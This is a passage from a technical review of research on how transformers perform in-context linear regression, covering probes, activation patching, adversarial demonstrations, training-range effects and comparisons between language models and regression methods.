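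The researchers attribute much of the problem to multiplication, because every gradient step multiplies residuals by inputs. When they trained small transformers on the separate operations, two layers were enough to copy numbers or apply a fixed linear map with an error of 10⁻⁸. For multiplying pairs of numbers, even eight layers only reduced the error to 10⁻⁶. They also prove that a single softmax layer with one head can't square its inputs exactly. Good approximations are still possible over a limited range, and may be all that a network needs for prompts like those it saw in training.

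To fix this, they first replaced softmax attention with operations that can multiply exactly, such as linear attention or gated convolutions, which multiply two filtered copies of the sequence together. Ordinary training still left errors of about 10⁻⁵, so they then trained the network to reproduce a single gradient step instead of the final answer. They lowered the learning rate whenever gradients from different batches of data began to point in different directions, and averaged the updates over time. Applying the resulting three-layer networks repeatedly reduced the error to about 10⁻¹³. The loss of accuracy on unfamiliar rules was also 10,000 times smaller than for a standard transformer.

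A network can learn gradient descent that carries over to new problems if its architecture suits the task and its training data includes the algorithm's steps. The networks in the minimum-norm debate were trained on regression answers alone, without those steps. This result therefore supports the claim that networks can represent the algorithm, but not that they ordinarily learn it.

### Prompts designed to mislead

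If two methods compute the same function, a prompt that makes one give a wrong answer will make the other give the same wrong answer. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* uses this to compare transformers with least squares and with one step of gradient descent, in the 20-dimensional setting of Garg and colleagues. An attacker picks a wrong answer, then alters a few demonstrations until the model outputs that answer.

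Methods whose answers are linear in the outputs are easy to attack. With a step size of 0.02, one gradient step on (3, 4) → 10 predicts 0.6 for the query (1, 0), and an attacker can raise that to 6 by changing the 10 to 100. Least squares is equally vulnerable because its answer is also linear in the outputs. The attackers could usually succeed against GPT-2-style networks by altering a single input, but generally had to alter several outputs. This fits Naim and colleagues' finding that the answers grow more slowly than the outputs in the prompt.

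Attacks designed for one gradient step made the GPT-2-style networks less accurate but did not steer them to the chosen answer, whatever their depth. Attacks designed for least squares led some, but not all, of the networks to predictions similar to those of least squares. The disagreement was larger for prompts designed to fool a transformer. Least squares usually gave a quite different answer on these prompts, and the gap widened as the chosen answer moved further from the correct one. Transformers thus seem to have weaknesses of their own in addition to those of least squares.

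The networks also seem to have different weaknesses from each other. Attacks carried over well between 3-layer or 6-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They carried over poorly between larger networks, even though those networks were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts. If the networks' weaknesses do differ, a single named algorithm can't describe all of them on all prompts.

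The study calls its evidence indirect. An attack searches for prompts on which a model goes wrong, so it will find where an approximation is worst. Two networks could approximate the same algorithm with different errors, and attacks on one could then fail on the other. The attacks do show that the predictions don't match on every prompt.

Stronger evidence comes from adversarial training, in which researchers added misleading prompts to the training data of 8-layer networks. The networks became much more resistant to such prompts, and those trained on prompts with 3 altered demonstrations also resisted attacks that altered 7. Training on altered inputs reduced accuracy on clean prompts only slightly. Least squares has no resistance to such attacks, so these networks compute a different function, even though their answers on ordinary prompts are close to those of least squares.

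### Broader training data

One objection is that all these networks trained on too narrow a range of prompts, and broader training does help. Hill and colleagues found that a network trained on inputs of three different sizes lost much less accuracy on other sizes than one trained on a single size. When Naim and colleagues widened the training range for lines from ±1 to ±5, for both inputs and coefficients, the error for test coefficients up to ±10 fell from 27.1 to 1.6. The Bayesian estimate for the wider range had an error of about 5.6.

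The wider range came with lower precision. Within the original range of ±1, the new network's error was 0.01, up from 0.000009. With a training range of ±10 it was 0.13, and with ±100 the network failed to learn the task properly. An exact solver should not lose precision when it covers a wider range, but a network of fixed size that approximates the answer might well do so.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how broad the range of training rules must be for a network to generalize beyond it. They used 10 dimensions, up to 50 demonstrations and rules of length 1, so each rule is a point on a sphere. The training rules came from a cap of the sphere, meaning all rules within an angle φ of a fixed direction, and at φ = 180° the cap is the whole sphere. They trained a separate network for every 15° step in φ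 and tested each one on rules at all angles.

Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well only on rules from their own cap. Those trained on larger caps did equally well on rules from the whole sphere, including those almost opposite the centre of the cap. Noise in the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°. Goddard and colleagues found nearly the same threshold in 3 dimensions, where a 120° cap leaves out a quarter of the sphere. In 10 dimensions it leaves out only 6%, which makes the 10-dimensional result look less surprising on its own.

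The Bayesian account can't easily explain this success. An estimate that averages training rules can't reach far beyond the cap, and with many demonstrations it settles on the closest rule inside it. For a rule 175° from the centre and a cap of 120°, the closest training rule is 55° away. This gives an expected squared error of 0.85, only a little better than the 1 from always answering 0. The networks above the threshold had errors close to 0. Even those trained on caps as small as 45° beat the Bayesian estimate on such rules, and they also handled rules shorter than any in training. As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues with large pools of tasks, training on part of the task space produced networks that generalized more widely than the best estimator for that part.

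Specialising still helped on familiar tasks. With few demonstrations, networks trained on caps of up to 90° were more accurate than least squares on rules from their own cap. Networks above the threshold had errors similar to those of least squares, but their errors didn't drop to exactly 0 after 10 demonstrations.

The results of Hill and colleagues and of Goddard and colleagues don't conflict. The rules in a cap vary in all 10 dimensions, whereas the rules in the subspace experiment varied in only half of them. Variation in every dimension is evidently not enough by itself, since narrow caps also provide it and networks trained on them fail. Goddard and colleagues suggest that similarity matters, and measure it by the dot product of two rules. At the threshold, even the most distant test rule has a dot product of about 0.5 or more with some training rule. In the subspace experiment, a test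 rule from the complement has a dot product of 0 with every training rule.

Goddard and colleagues found a similar but less clear threshold, at about 105°, when they restricted the inputs. This suggests that the network in Hill and colleagues' input experiment might have generalised to new inputs if its training inputs had been varied enough.

Increasing a network's capacity is less promising than broadening its training data. Networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers all had the same threshold in the cap experiments. Deeper networks were not consistently more robust to altered demonstrations, and precision hardly improved beyond 32 layers. Up to a point, depth seems to improve accuracy on familiar prompts more than it widens the range of prompts a network can handle.

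### An algorithm with a limited range

Supporters of the algorithmic accounts can also reply that a network may carry out a real algorithm approximately, and only for inputs of the usual size. A sudden collapse is no argument against this. Newton's iteration for 1/s, for example, gives these results after three iterations from the fixed guess 0.4:

| s | 1/s | After three iterations |
|---|---|---|
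| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.246 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.167 | −2.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −656 |

When s is between 1 and 4, the result is within 2% of the right answer. The same procedure gives a useless result at 5 and one that is even further off at 10. A network that had learned these three iterations from problems with s between 1 and 4 would also lose accuracy sharply as the inputs grew. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about one gradient step in their theorem on changes in the input covariance.

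This reply works best for changes in the size of the inputs. It doesn't explain the collapse for large coefficients, because the weights from Newton's iteration are still proportional to the outputs. To explain that, a supporter must also assume that the network multiplies by the outputs only approximately, which the multiplication experiments make plausible.

The claim that a network approximates least squares becomes harder to test from its outputs alone as more approximation error is allowed. Any network that is accurate on familiar prompts could count as an approximate least-squares solver with a limited range, and no failure on unfamiliar prompts would refute that description. The claim is informative only if the network also computes the algorithm's intermediate results, such as residuals, partial fits or an approximate inverse, and if changing them changes the network's answer as it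 would in the algorithm.

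## What the network computes on the way to its answer

Gradient descent, Newton's iteration and a closed-form solver all end at the minimum-norm fit, so we can't tell from a network's final answers which of them it runs. Their intermediate results differ, though. For example, only the rule (2, 1) fits the demonstrations (3, 4) → 10 and (0.8, −0.6) → 1. The table gives the weights each method reaches on these demonstrations after a given number of updates. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 with a step size of 0.02, Newton's iteration starts from M = 0.02I, and the closed-form solver adds one demonstration at a time with a negligible ridge penalty.

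| Updates | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration | Closed-form solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.62, 0.79) | (0.93, 1.18) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| 2 | (0.93, 1.18) | (1.19, 1.45) | (2, 1) |
| 8 | (1.31, 1.50) | (2.00, 1.00) | finished |

A network may also reach the right answer without computing w. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) point this out in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* for rules with a single coordinate. Given the demonstration 2 → 6 and the query 4, a network can divide 6 by 2 to get w = 3, then multiply by 4 to get 12. It can also get 12 without computing w, by dividing 4 by 2 and multiplying the demonstrated output, 6, by the result.

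### Probing for the moment vector and the weights

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's internal vectors while the network stays frozen. Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained on 4-dimensional regression for the minimum-norm weight vector and the moment vector Xᵀy. The moment vector is the sum of each demonstrated input multiplied by its output, which is (30.8, 39.4) in the example above. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each number of demonstrations. Each probe took a learned weighted average of the network's vectors over the positions in the prompt and passed it to either a linear map or a two-layer network.

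The probes could read the moment vector from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12. The two-layer probes did better than the linear ones, so the network seems to store both quantities nonlinearly, whereas the theoretical constructions store them as plain coordinates. The probes relied mainly on the position of the latest output, yₙ, but with four or more demonstrations they relied about equally on all the output positions after the fourth.

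The network has no access to the next query when it processes yₙ. If the regression weights w can be read from its activations at that position, this suggests that it summarises the demonstrations in advance, rather than comparing each one with the query as a kernel method would. It is also some evidence against the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, in which no layer stores w.

As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a second transformer on prompts in which every regression weight was always 1, so it could predict the answers without learning from the demonstrations. They then gave it prompts with random weights and trained probes on its internal vectors. These probes did much worse than the original ones, so the original result isn't one that any transformer would produce on such prompts.

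The control doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds, since the decoded weights could be a by-product that later layers don't use. A flexible probe may also compute part of w itself. In four dimensions, XᵀX and Xᵀy together contain only 14 different numbers, which are enough for a nonlinear probe to solve for w even if the network hasn't. The order in which Xᵀy and w appear doesn't distinguish between gradient descent, Newton's iteration and the closed-form solution either, since all three use Xᵀy to get w.

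### Matching layers to optimiser steps

If each layer improves a rough fit, the rate of improvement may show which optimiser the network resembles. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tested this on a 12-layer network trained exactly as Garg and colleagues had trained theirs. They froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer to get a prediction from each. They compared these predictions with those of gradient descent and Newton's iteration after different numbers of steps.

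Their main measure is the cosine similarity between the two methods' errors. For each prompt, they listed each method's errors after one demonstration, after two, and so on, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps that gave the highest average cosine.

The best-matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer, from 2 at layer 3 to 8 at layer 5, 14 at layer 7 and 20 at layer 9. The matching number of gradient steps grew much faster, from about 50 at layer 6 to about 200 at layer 7 and at least 400 at layer 8. Between layers 3 and 8, the network's error also fell at an accelerating rate, as the error of Newton's iteration does.

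In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues made the problem harder for gradient descent by drawing inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer network still matched 21 Newton iterations, about as many as before. A fixed preconditioning matrix can't explain this, because the directions changed with every prompt.

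Fu and colleagues also trained new readouts on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, and a readout from the first layer predicted as well as the full ten-layer network. Training new readouts therefore doesn't by itself explain the improvement with depth.

Other evidence suggests that the transformer approximates the fit instead of computing it exactly. Even at the last layer, its similarity to least squares dipped when the number of demonstrations was close to the dimension, but its similarity to Newton's iteration didn't. In that range, a limited number of iterations doesn't fully converge along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

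Fu and colleagues don't claim that the network runs Newton's iteration in particular, which would be much harder to show. They found that BFGS, a method that builds up an estimate of the inverse from successive gradients, also matched the layers' rate of progress. They note that a variant of gradient descent can reach the same rate, so the result is compatible with accelerated methods like GD++.

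Measured by cosine similarity, conjugate gradient, which combines the current gradient with earlier steps, matched every layer from 3 to 9 at least as closely as Newton's iteration did. At layer 6, for instance, the highest similarity was 0.957 for conjugate gradient and 0.954 for Newton's iteration. The case for a Newton-like method therefore depends on how quickly the match advances through the layers, a trend that covers only about seven layers.

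A shared convergence rate can't show whether the network runs Newton's iteration or gradient descent, because k Newton iterations give the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps. A network whose layers did the work of 1, 2, 4 and 8 gradient steps would make the same predictions as Newton's iteration. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find the approximate inverse M inside the network.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Running 21 iterations this way would take 29 layers, but the trained network has 12, so it can't be using this construction. Its last few layers improved the fit more slowly. Fu and colleagues suggest that once the error is tiny, training does little to make the later layers more exact. This might also explain the plateau that *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* found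 in much deeper networks.

### A softmax layer that researchers can read

In a small enough network, researchers can work out the algorithm from the trained weights, without a probe. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* for a single layer of softmax attention with no feed-forward part. Their prompts had 40 demonstrations in 5 dimensions, with each x and its y in the same token. The noise had variance 0.1, and the task weights had an average squared length of 1.

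Training started from random weights, but two numbers per head, ω and μ, soon described everything that affected the prediction. Each head scored a demonstration x against a query q as ω(x · q). Its output was μ times the average of the demonstrated outputs, weighted by the softmax of these scores, so each head performs kernel regression.

With one head, ω was about 0.52. With two heads, training found a different solution, in which ω was about 0.13 for one head and −0.13 for the other, while μ was about 3.5 and −3.5. The positive head gives more weight to demonstrations that resemble the query, and the negative head gives more weight to those that don't. The layer subtracts the second average from the first. When the scores are small, exp(z) is close to 1 + z, and the difference is approximately

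(η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) · q

where x̄ is the average of the demonstrated inputs and η = 2ωμ for the positive head. Apart from the subtraction of x̄, this is one gradient step from w = 0. The trained values give η ≈ 0.89, and the theory of He and colleagues puts the best value at 0.88. Unlike a single weighted average, the difference between two averages can lie outside the range of the demonstrated outputs once the layer multiplies it by μ.

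Adding heads didn't change the algorithm. In a network with four heads, one was positive, two together acted as the negative head, and the fourth had almost no effect. He et al. also replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions that are roughly linear near zero. The individual weights changed, but η stayed between 0.88 and 1.01.

This algorithm is far from least squares, because it doesn't correct for overlap among the inputs. Given a single demonstration, such as (3, 4) → 10, both heads put all their weight on the same output, so their contributions cancel and the formula gives 0 for every query, including (3, 4) itself. With the 40 demonstrations used in training, one gradient step has an expected error of about 0.14, compared with about 0.015 for least squares, excluding the noise in the query's own output.

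He and colleagues describe the layer as nearly Bayes-optimal up to a constant factor. For these prompts, their bound allows about 2.1 times the lowest possible error, counting the noise in the query's output. The factor grows without limit as the noise shrinks, because the error of least squares goes to zero but the error of a single gradient step doesn't.

Softmax has one practical advantage over linear attention. Its attention weights always add up to one, so the layer adjusts to the number of demonstrations. After training on 40 demonstrations, its error kept falling as the test prompts grew to 100, while the error of a linear-attention layer started to rise.

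This explanation is much more complete than one from a probe, but it covers a much simpler network. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that each middle layer of a deep transformer achieves what would take many gradient steps, and nobody can work out what such a layer computes from two numbers per head.

### Moving a rule to another prompt

To show that a network uses an internal quantity, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, applied a patching test previously used on language models to transformers trained from scratch. Their main network had three layers and learned 6-dimensional regression. They recorded one of its internal vectors while it processed a prompt with demonstrations, then inserted that vector while it processed a prompt with only a query.

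The network's squared error on the bare query was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, so the copied vector carried information about the rule and later layers used it. The training rules came from six overlapping groups, each centred on a different coordinate axis. By a rough calculation, a vector that only identified the group would leave about 60% of the error from guessing, whereas the copied vector left about 20%.

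The effect appeared only with certain prompt formats and became weaker in deeper networks. Yang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks spread the information over several layers, or compute the least-squares solution again for each query.

Copying a vector also copies everything else it contains. The experiment shows that a single vector can hold most of a rule, but not that any part of that vector behaves like the coordinates of w. It could hold the moment vector, for example, with later layers doing the rest of the calculation.

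### Editing the weights directly

A more demanding test is to change the encoded w to a chosen value and check that the predictions change to match. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for rules with one coordinate, y = wx. They trained 25 small transformers with one to five layers and internal vectors of 2 to 32 coordinates. Probes found w in the larger networks, usually encoded linearly, but often failed to find it in the smaller ones. Some networks encoded w².

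They then trained probes in the reverse direction, to predict a network's internal vector from w and w². They replaced the vector with the one predicted for w = 0.5 and calculated the new w from the network's answers. The edit worked in 4 of the 25 networks, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16. In networks that encoded w², the answers implied values of both 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square.

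The four successes are good evidence that those networks calculate their answers from an encoded w. The failures are harder to interpret because some of these networks may not compute w at all, while others may keep copies of it that the edit didn't change.

The experiment also can't test the minimum-norm account. With one coordinate, any demonstration with a nonzero input determines w completely, so there is never a choice between exact fits.

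Strong evidence would come from the same edit in several dimensions, on a prompt with too few demonstrations. Suppose the prompt contains only (3, 4) → 10, and the encoded weights are (1.2, 1.6). If the network computes w · x from them, an edit should change its answers to all queries as follows:

| Query | Before the edit | Weights changed to (2, 1) | Weights changed to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
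| (1, 0) | 1.2 | 2 | 0 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| (6, 8) | 20 | 20 | 8 |

The rule (2, 1) also fits the demonstration, so the answer for (6, 8) should stay the same while the others change. An edit that only disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The rule (0, 1) contradicts the demonstration. If the answer for (6, 8) stayed near 20 after that edit, the network would still be getting information from the demonstration by another route.

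None of the studies described here has done this for a w with several coordinates. It would be difficult, because the probes of Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the encoding is nonlinear and that, in longer prompts, copies of w exist at many positions. Researchers could start by trying the method in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) on each coordinate of w. The method fits a regression from a language model's internal vectors to a continuous quantity, shifts a vector along the fitted direction until the predicted value reaches a target, and lets the model continue from there. The paper applies it to verb bias, a property of language.

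An edit in a middle layer could show how the network computes its final weights, which even a successful edit of the final weights could not. Suppose a researcher adds (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to (3, 4), to a partial fit of (0.9, 1.2). Under gradient descent, the later steps would complete the fit along (3, 4) but leave the added part unchanged, so the network would end at (2, 1). Newton's iteration recalculates the weights from M and Xᵀy, so the added part would disappear and the network would end at (1.2, 1.6).

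## Whether language models trained on text do regression on their prompts

Most of the evidence for minimum-norm regression comes from transformers trained only on regression prompts. Pretrained language models differ from these transformers in their training data, the form of their inputs and their training loss, so the evidence may not apply to them.

### From regression prompts to text

A transformer trained on regression receives each input as a vector of exact numbers, whereas a language model receives a number as one or more tokens, such as "3", "." and "27", and has to compute the number's size from them before it can do arithmetic. The language model's training text also contains few lists of outputs from rules whose weights were drawn from a Gaussian. In the numerical rules it does contain, whole-number weights such as (2, 1) are probably far more common than weights such as (1.2,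 1.6).

The loss matters because the Bayesian argument for the minimum-norm fit depends on squared error, which favors the average of the possible answers. Language models are instead trained on text with cross-entropy, which favors giving a high probability to the token that comes next. Suppose again that every training rule had length 3. After the demonstration (3, 4) → 10, two rules remain, and for the query (1, 0) they give 2.99 and −0.59. A network trained on squared error should answer 1.2, the average. A network trained on the same problems as text should give each of the two answers about half of the probability and 1.2 almost none. If a researcher always takes the most probable token, the output will be one of the two answers. With a Gaussian prior, the average is also the most probable answer, so this conflict does not arise.

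### Predicting numbers from numbers

The simplest way to test whether a language model does regression is to put numerical examples in its prompt. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru et al., 2024) did this with 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each prompt listed input-output pairs in a format like "Feature 1: 0.52, Output: 31.9", with an instruction to reply with only a number.

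In the linear tests, the inputs came from a standard Gaussian and were rounded to two decimals, and the nonzero weights came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 100. The main tests had one to three inputs, some of which could be irrelevant, and 50 demonstrations. The table gives the mean absolute error over 100 random problems with three inputs, only one of which affected the output.

| Method | Error |
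|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude 3 Opus came third out of 31 methods here, behind linear regression and linear regression with polynomial terms, and it came first on the problems with a single input. Its error was close to the limit set by rounding. Rounding changes an input by 0.0025 on average and the average weight is 50, so rounding the query alone causes an error of about 0.125. Gradient boosting and random forests are weaker baselines than they may seem, because both combine decision trees, which approximate a straight line with steps.

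The models also did well on some curves. Eight of the ten best methods on one test function, a rising line with oscillations, were language models. A linear fit to the raw input can't follow such a curve, so it can't explain in general how these models predict numbers. The models did poorly on functions that Vacareanu and colleagues generated from random neural networks. The models' explanations of their predictions sometimes didn't match the numbers they had predicted, so they are little help in identifying the method.

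In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, mainly Qwen-3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, on functions of one to four inputs with up to 49 demonstrations. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Each process has a kernel k(x, x′) that sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. They used the squared exponential kernel, which gives very smooth curves, and the Matérn ½ kernel, which gives jagged ones.

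For comparison, they ran Gaussian-process regression on the same demonstrations. Its prediction is

k_qᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

where K holds the kernel values between the demonstrated inputs, k_q holds those between the query and each demonstrated input, and σ² is the noise variance. If the kernel is the dot product x · x′, then K is XXᵀ and the formula is ordinary ridge regression. Akata and colleagues didn't include that kernel, so they compared the models with a relative of the minimum-norm fit but not with the fit itself.

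As the number of demonstrations grew, the error of the Qwen-3 models generally approached that of Gaussian-process regression. Their error was well below the expected error of a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the closest demonstrated input. The 14- and 32-billion-weight models did better than the smallest one, with no significant difference between them. Among the Llama models, only the largest, with 70 billion weights, sometimes beat the nearest-neighbour rule. The Mistral models did very poorly.

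Both reference methods have weaknesses. The paper gives the functions and the noise the same variance, 0.001, so the difference between two noisy outputs has a variance of at least 0.002, however close their inputs are. A single output also has a variance of 0.002, so always answering 0 would do at least as well as the nearest-neighbour rule. The models sometimes beat the stronger reference, Gaussian-process regression, when they had few demonstrations. No method can do that on average if the regression uses the true kernel and variances, so either the regression wasn't optimal or the difference was due to chance.

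### An apparent preference for rough functions

Akata and colleagues also tried to infer whether the models were biased toward particular kinds of function. For each kernel, they calculated how probable a model's answers were under the distribution predicted by Gaussian-process regression. For functions of one input, the answers were most probable under the Matérn ½ kernel and least probable under the squared exponential, which is consistent with a bias toward rough functions.

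This measure favours rough kernels regardless of how the model answers, because their predictions have larger variances. Suppose a smooth kernel predicts 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rough kernel predicts 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model answers 1.3. The answer is closer to the smooth kernel's prediction, but its log-likelihood is −2.20 under the smooth kernel and 0.19 under the rough one, leaving out a shared constant. Akata and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing the language model with Gaussian-process regression with a squared exponential kernel. The measure wrongly attributed its answers to the Matérn ½ kernel.

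To correct for this, they added the same extra variance to every kernel's prediction and estimated its size from the pooled errors. In the example, an extra variance of 0.25 changes the log-likelihoods to 0.50 and 0.10, so the smooth kernel now fits better. After the correction, the models' answers were more probable under smoother kernels for some test functions. The answers still fitted squared-exponential curves better when the curves varied over short distances than over long ones. With three or four inputs, the preference for rough functions was absent even without the correction.

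Training can change these preferences. Akata and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight model on prompts made from smooth functions, using either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. Both methods reduced its error towards that of Gaussian-process regression and made its answers more consistent with smooth kernels. The model's apparent prior thus moved with its training data, as the Bayesian view predicts.

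### What a test of the minimum norm would need

Almost any sensible method predicts well when demonstrations are plentiful, so accurate predictions aren't evidence of a minimum-norm fit. In the main linear tests of Vacareanu and colleagues, the prompts gave 50 demonstrations of a function with at most three weights and an intercept, so only one linear rule fits, apart from rounding. With a single input variable, a model need not fit a rule at all. Given 2 → 6 and 4 → 12, it can answer 9 for the query 3 by averaging 6 and 12.

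The learning curves of Akata and colleagues include prompts with fewer demonstrations than the function has inputs, such as three demonstrations of a function of four inputs. But the functions are curved, and the study reports average errors instead of comparing each answer with the minimum-norm prediction.

A direct test could use underdetermined prompts like (3, 4) → 10, for which plausible methods give different answers:

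| Query | Minimum-norm fit | 2x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ + 3 | Copying the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| (6, 8) | 20 | 20 | 17 | 10 |

If simple whole-number rules are more common in text than other rules, the Bayesian view predicts answers like those in the middle columns. A proper test would need many random prompts with more inputs and several demonstrations. The model would also have to answer without writing out any working, because a model that knows statistics could calculate the pseudoinverse step by step in its reply, which would be little evidence of what its layers do with demonstrations in general.

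### Demonstrations as a change to the weights

Another argument that language models do something like regression starts from the mathematics of attention. Von Oswald and colleagues, who gave the one-layer construction for gradient descent, suspected that language models work similarly. But in a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, the first author wrote that they had tried to limit their claim to the simple problems they had studied. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extends the claim to GPT models, which it describes as implicitly fine-tuning themselves on the demonstrations in their prompts.

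Suppose gradient descent trains a linear layer with weight matrix W. Each training input xᵢ adds a matrix eᵢxᵢᵀ to W, where eᵢ is an error signal. For a new vector q, the trained layer outputs

(W + Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ)q = Wq + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ · q)

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values and the training inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues use the same equation in reverse, to rewrite attention as a weight update. In linear attention, the demonstrations contribute Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) to the output, where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i. This equals ΔW q, with ΔW = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, so the demonstrations have the same effect on the query as adding ΔW to the layer's weights. For example, a key of (3, 4) and a value of 0.2 give ΔW = (0.6, 0.8), which is the first gradient step for the demonstration (3, 4) → 10 with η = 0.02.

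The algebra is correct, but it holds for any keys and values, even random ones. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values are proportional to the residuals, which is what makes the update reduce the squared error. Nothing in the equation requires this of a language model. Every ΔW of this form is a gradient step on some loss, since a step of size 1 on

−Σ vᵢ · Wkᵢ

adds exactly Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ to W. But reducing that loss need not improve any prediction.

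The equation also requires linear attention. With softmax, the weight of each demonstration depends nonlinearly on the query, so no single ΔW works for every query. The demonstrations also reduce the attention weight on the query's own tokens. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse a relaxed form of attention and that the real mechanism may be more complex.

Even if the claim were true, it would support the minimum-norm account only indirectly. Dai and colleagues compare demonstrations with briefly fine-tuning the model's weights on text, not with fitting a vector w to pairs of x and y until the fit is exact.

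### Comparing demonstrations with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested their idea on six text-classification datasets, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They either gave each model up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples, with one gradient step per example. Fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce keys and values.

One of their measures starts from the queries that the model got wrong without demonstrations but right after fine-tuning. It gives the share of these that the model also got right with demonstrations in the prompt. The average was 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. The table shows the smaller model's results, in per cent:

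| Dataset | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, demonstrations | Shared corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| SST5 (sentiment) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| MR (film reviews) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Subj (subjectivity) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| CB (inference) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.5 |

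These shares are less impressive when compared with overall accuracy. On SST2, the model with demonstrations answered 92.7% of all queries correctly, so it isn't surprising that it correctly answered 91.8% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected. The share is well above overall accuracy only on some datasets, notably SST5 and CB, where it could mean that both methods fix the same easy mistakes.

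Dai and colleagues also measured how demonstrations and fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer, and calculated the cosine between the two changes. It averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, compared with about 0 for random changes. A cosine of 0.2 means the direction of one change accounts for only 4% of the squared length of the other, so the two changes mostly point in different directions.

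Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, show that the measure can produce such values from noise. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length 1 before calculating the changes. Let z be the original output, with length 1, and add two unrelated random vectors r and r′ to it, each of length √3 and orthogonal to z. The sums z + r and z + r′ both have length 2. After scaling, the two changes are

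(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2

Both contain −z/2, so their cosine is 0.25 even though r and r′ have nothing in common. Without the scaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-weight model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

Deutch and colleagues then applied the measures to models that can't learn in context because they haven't been trained. They also changed Dai and colleagues' comparison of attention weights so that it measures the similarity of the changes, not of the weights themselves. These are the averages over five datasets:

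| Model | Change in attention outputs | Change in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalisation trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The similarity of attention outputs therefore can't be evidence of a learned mechanism. The result for attention weights is less clear, because the trained model scored higher on average but not on every dataset.

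Deutch and colleagues also point out that in a forward pass, the change at each layer depends only on the layers below it, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the gradient at a layer also depends on the layers above. When they fine-tuned each layer separately, using a prediction made directly from that layer's output, the similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and that of attention weights from 0.27 to 0.34. These figures cover all six datasets. A looser correspondence might therefore exist, though the values are still low. The criticism doesn't apply to von Oswald and colleagues' construction, in which each layer takes a gradient step on a small linear rule and uses nothing from later layers.

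### Weights, order and output distributions

Shen and colleagues, who objected to treating the two kinds of model alike, also looked for signs of gradient descent in LLaMA-7B's weights. If von Oswald and colleagues' construction were scaled to LLaMA's size, over 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be 0. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near 0. This is weak evidence against gradient descent, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would make the constructed matrices dense without changing what they compute.

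They also found that the in-context learning ability of another model, GPT-J, changed little over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing. If GPT-J learns in context by gradient descent, many different settings of its weights must be able to do so.

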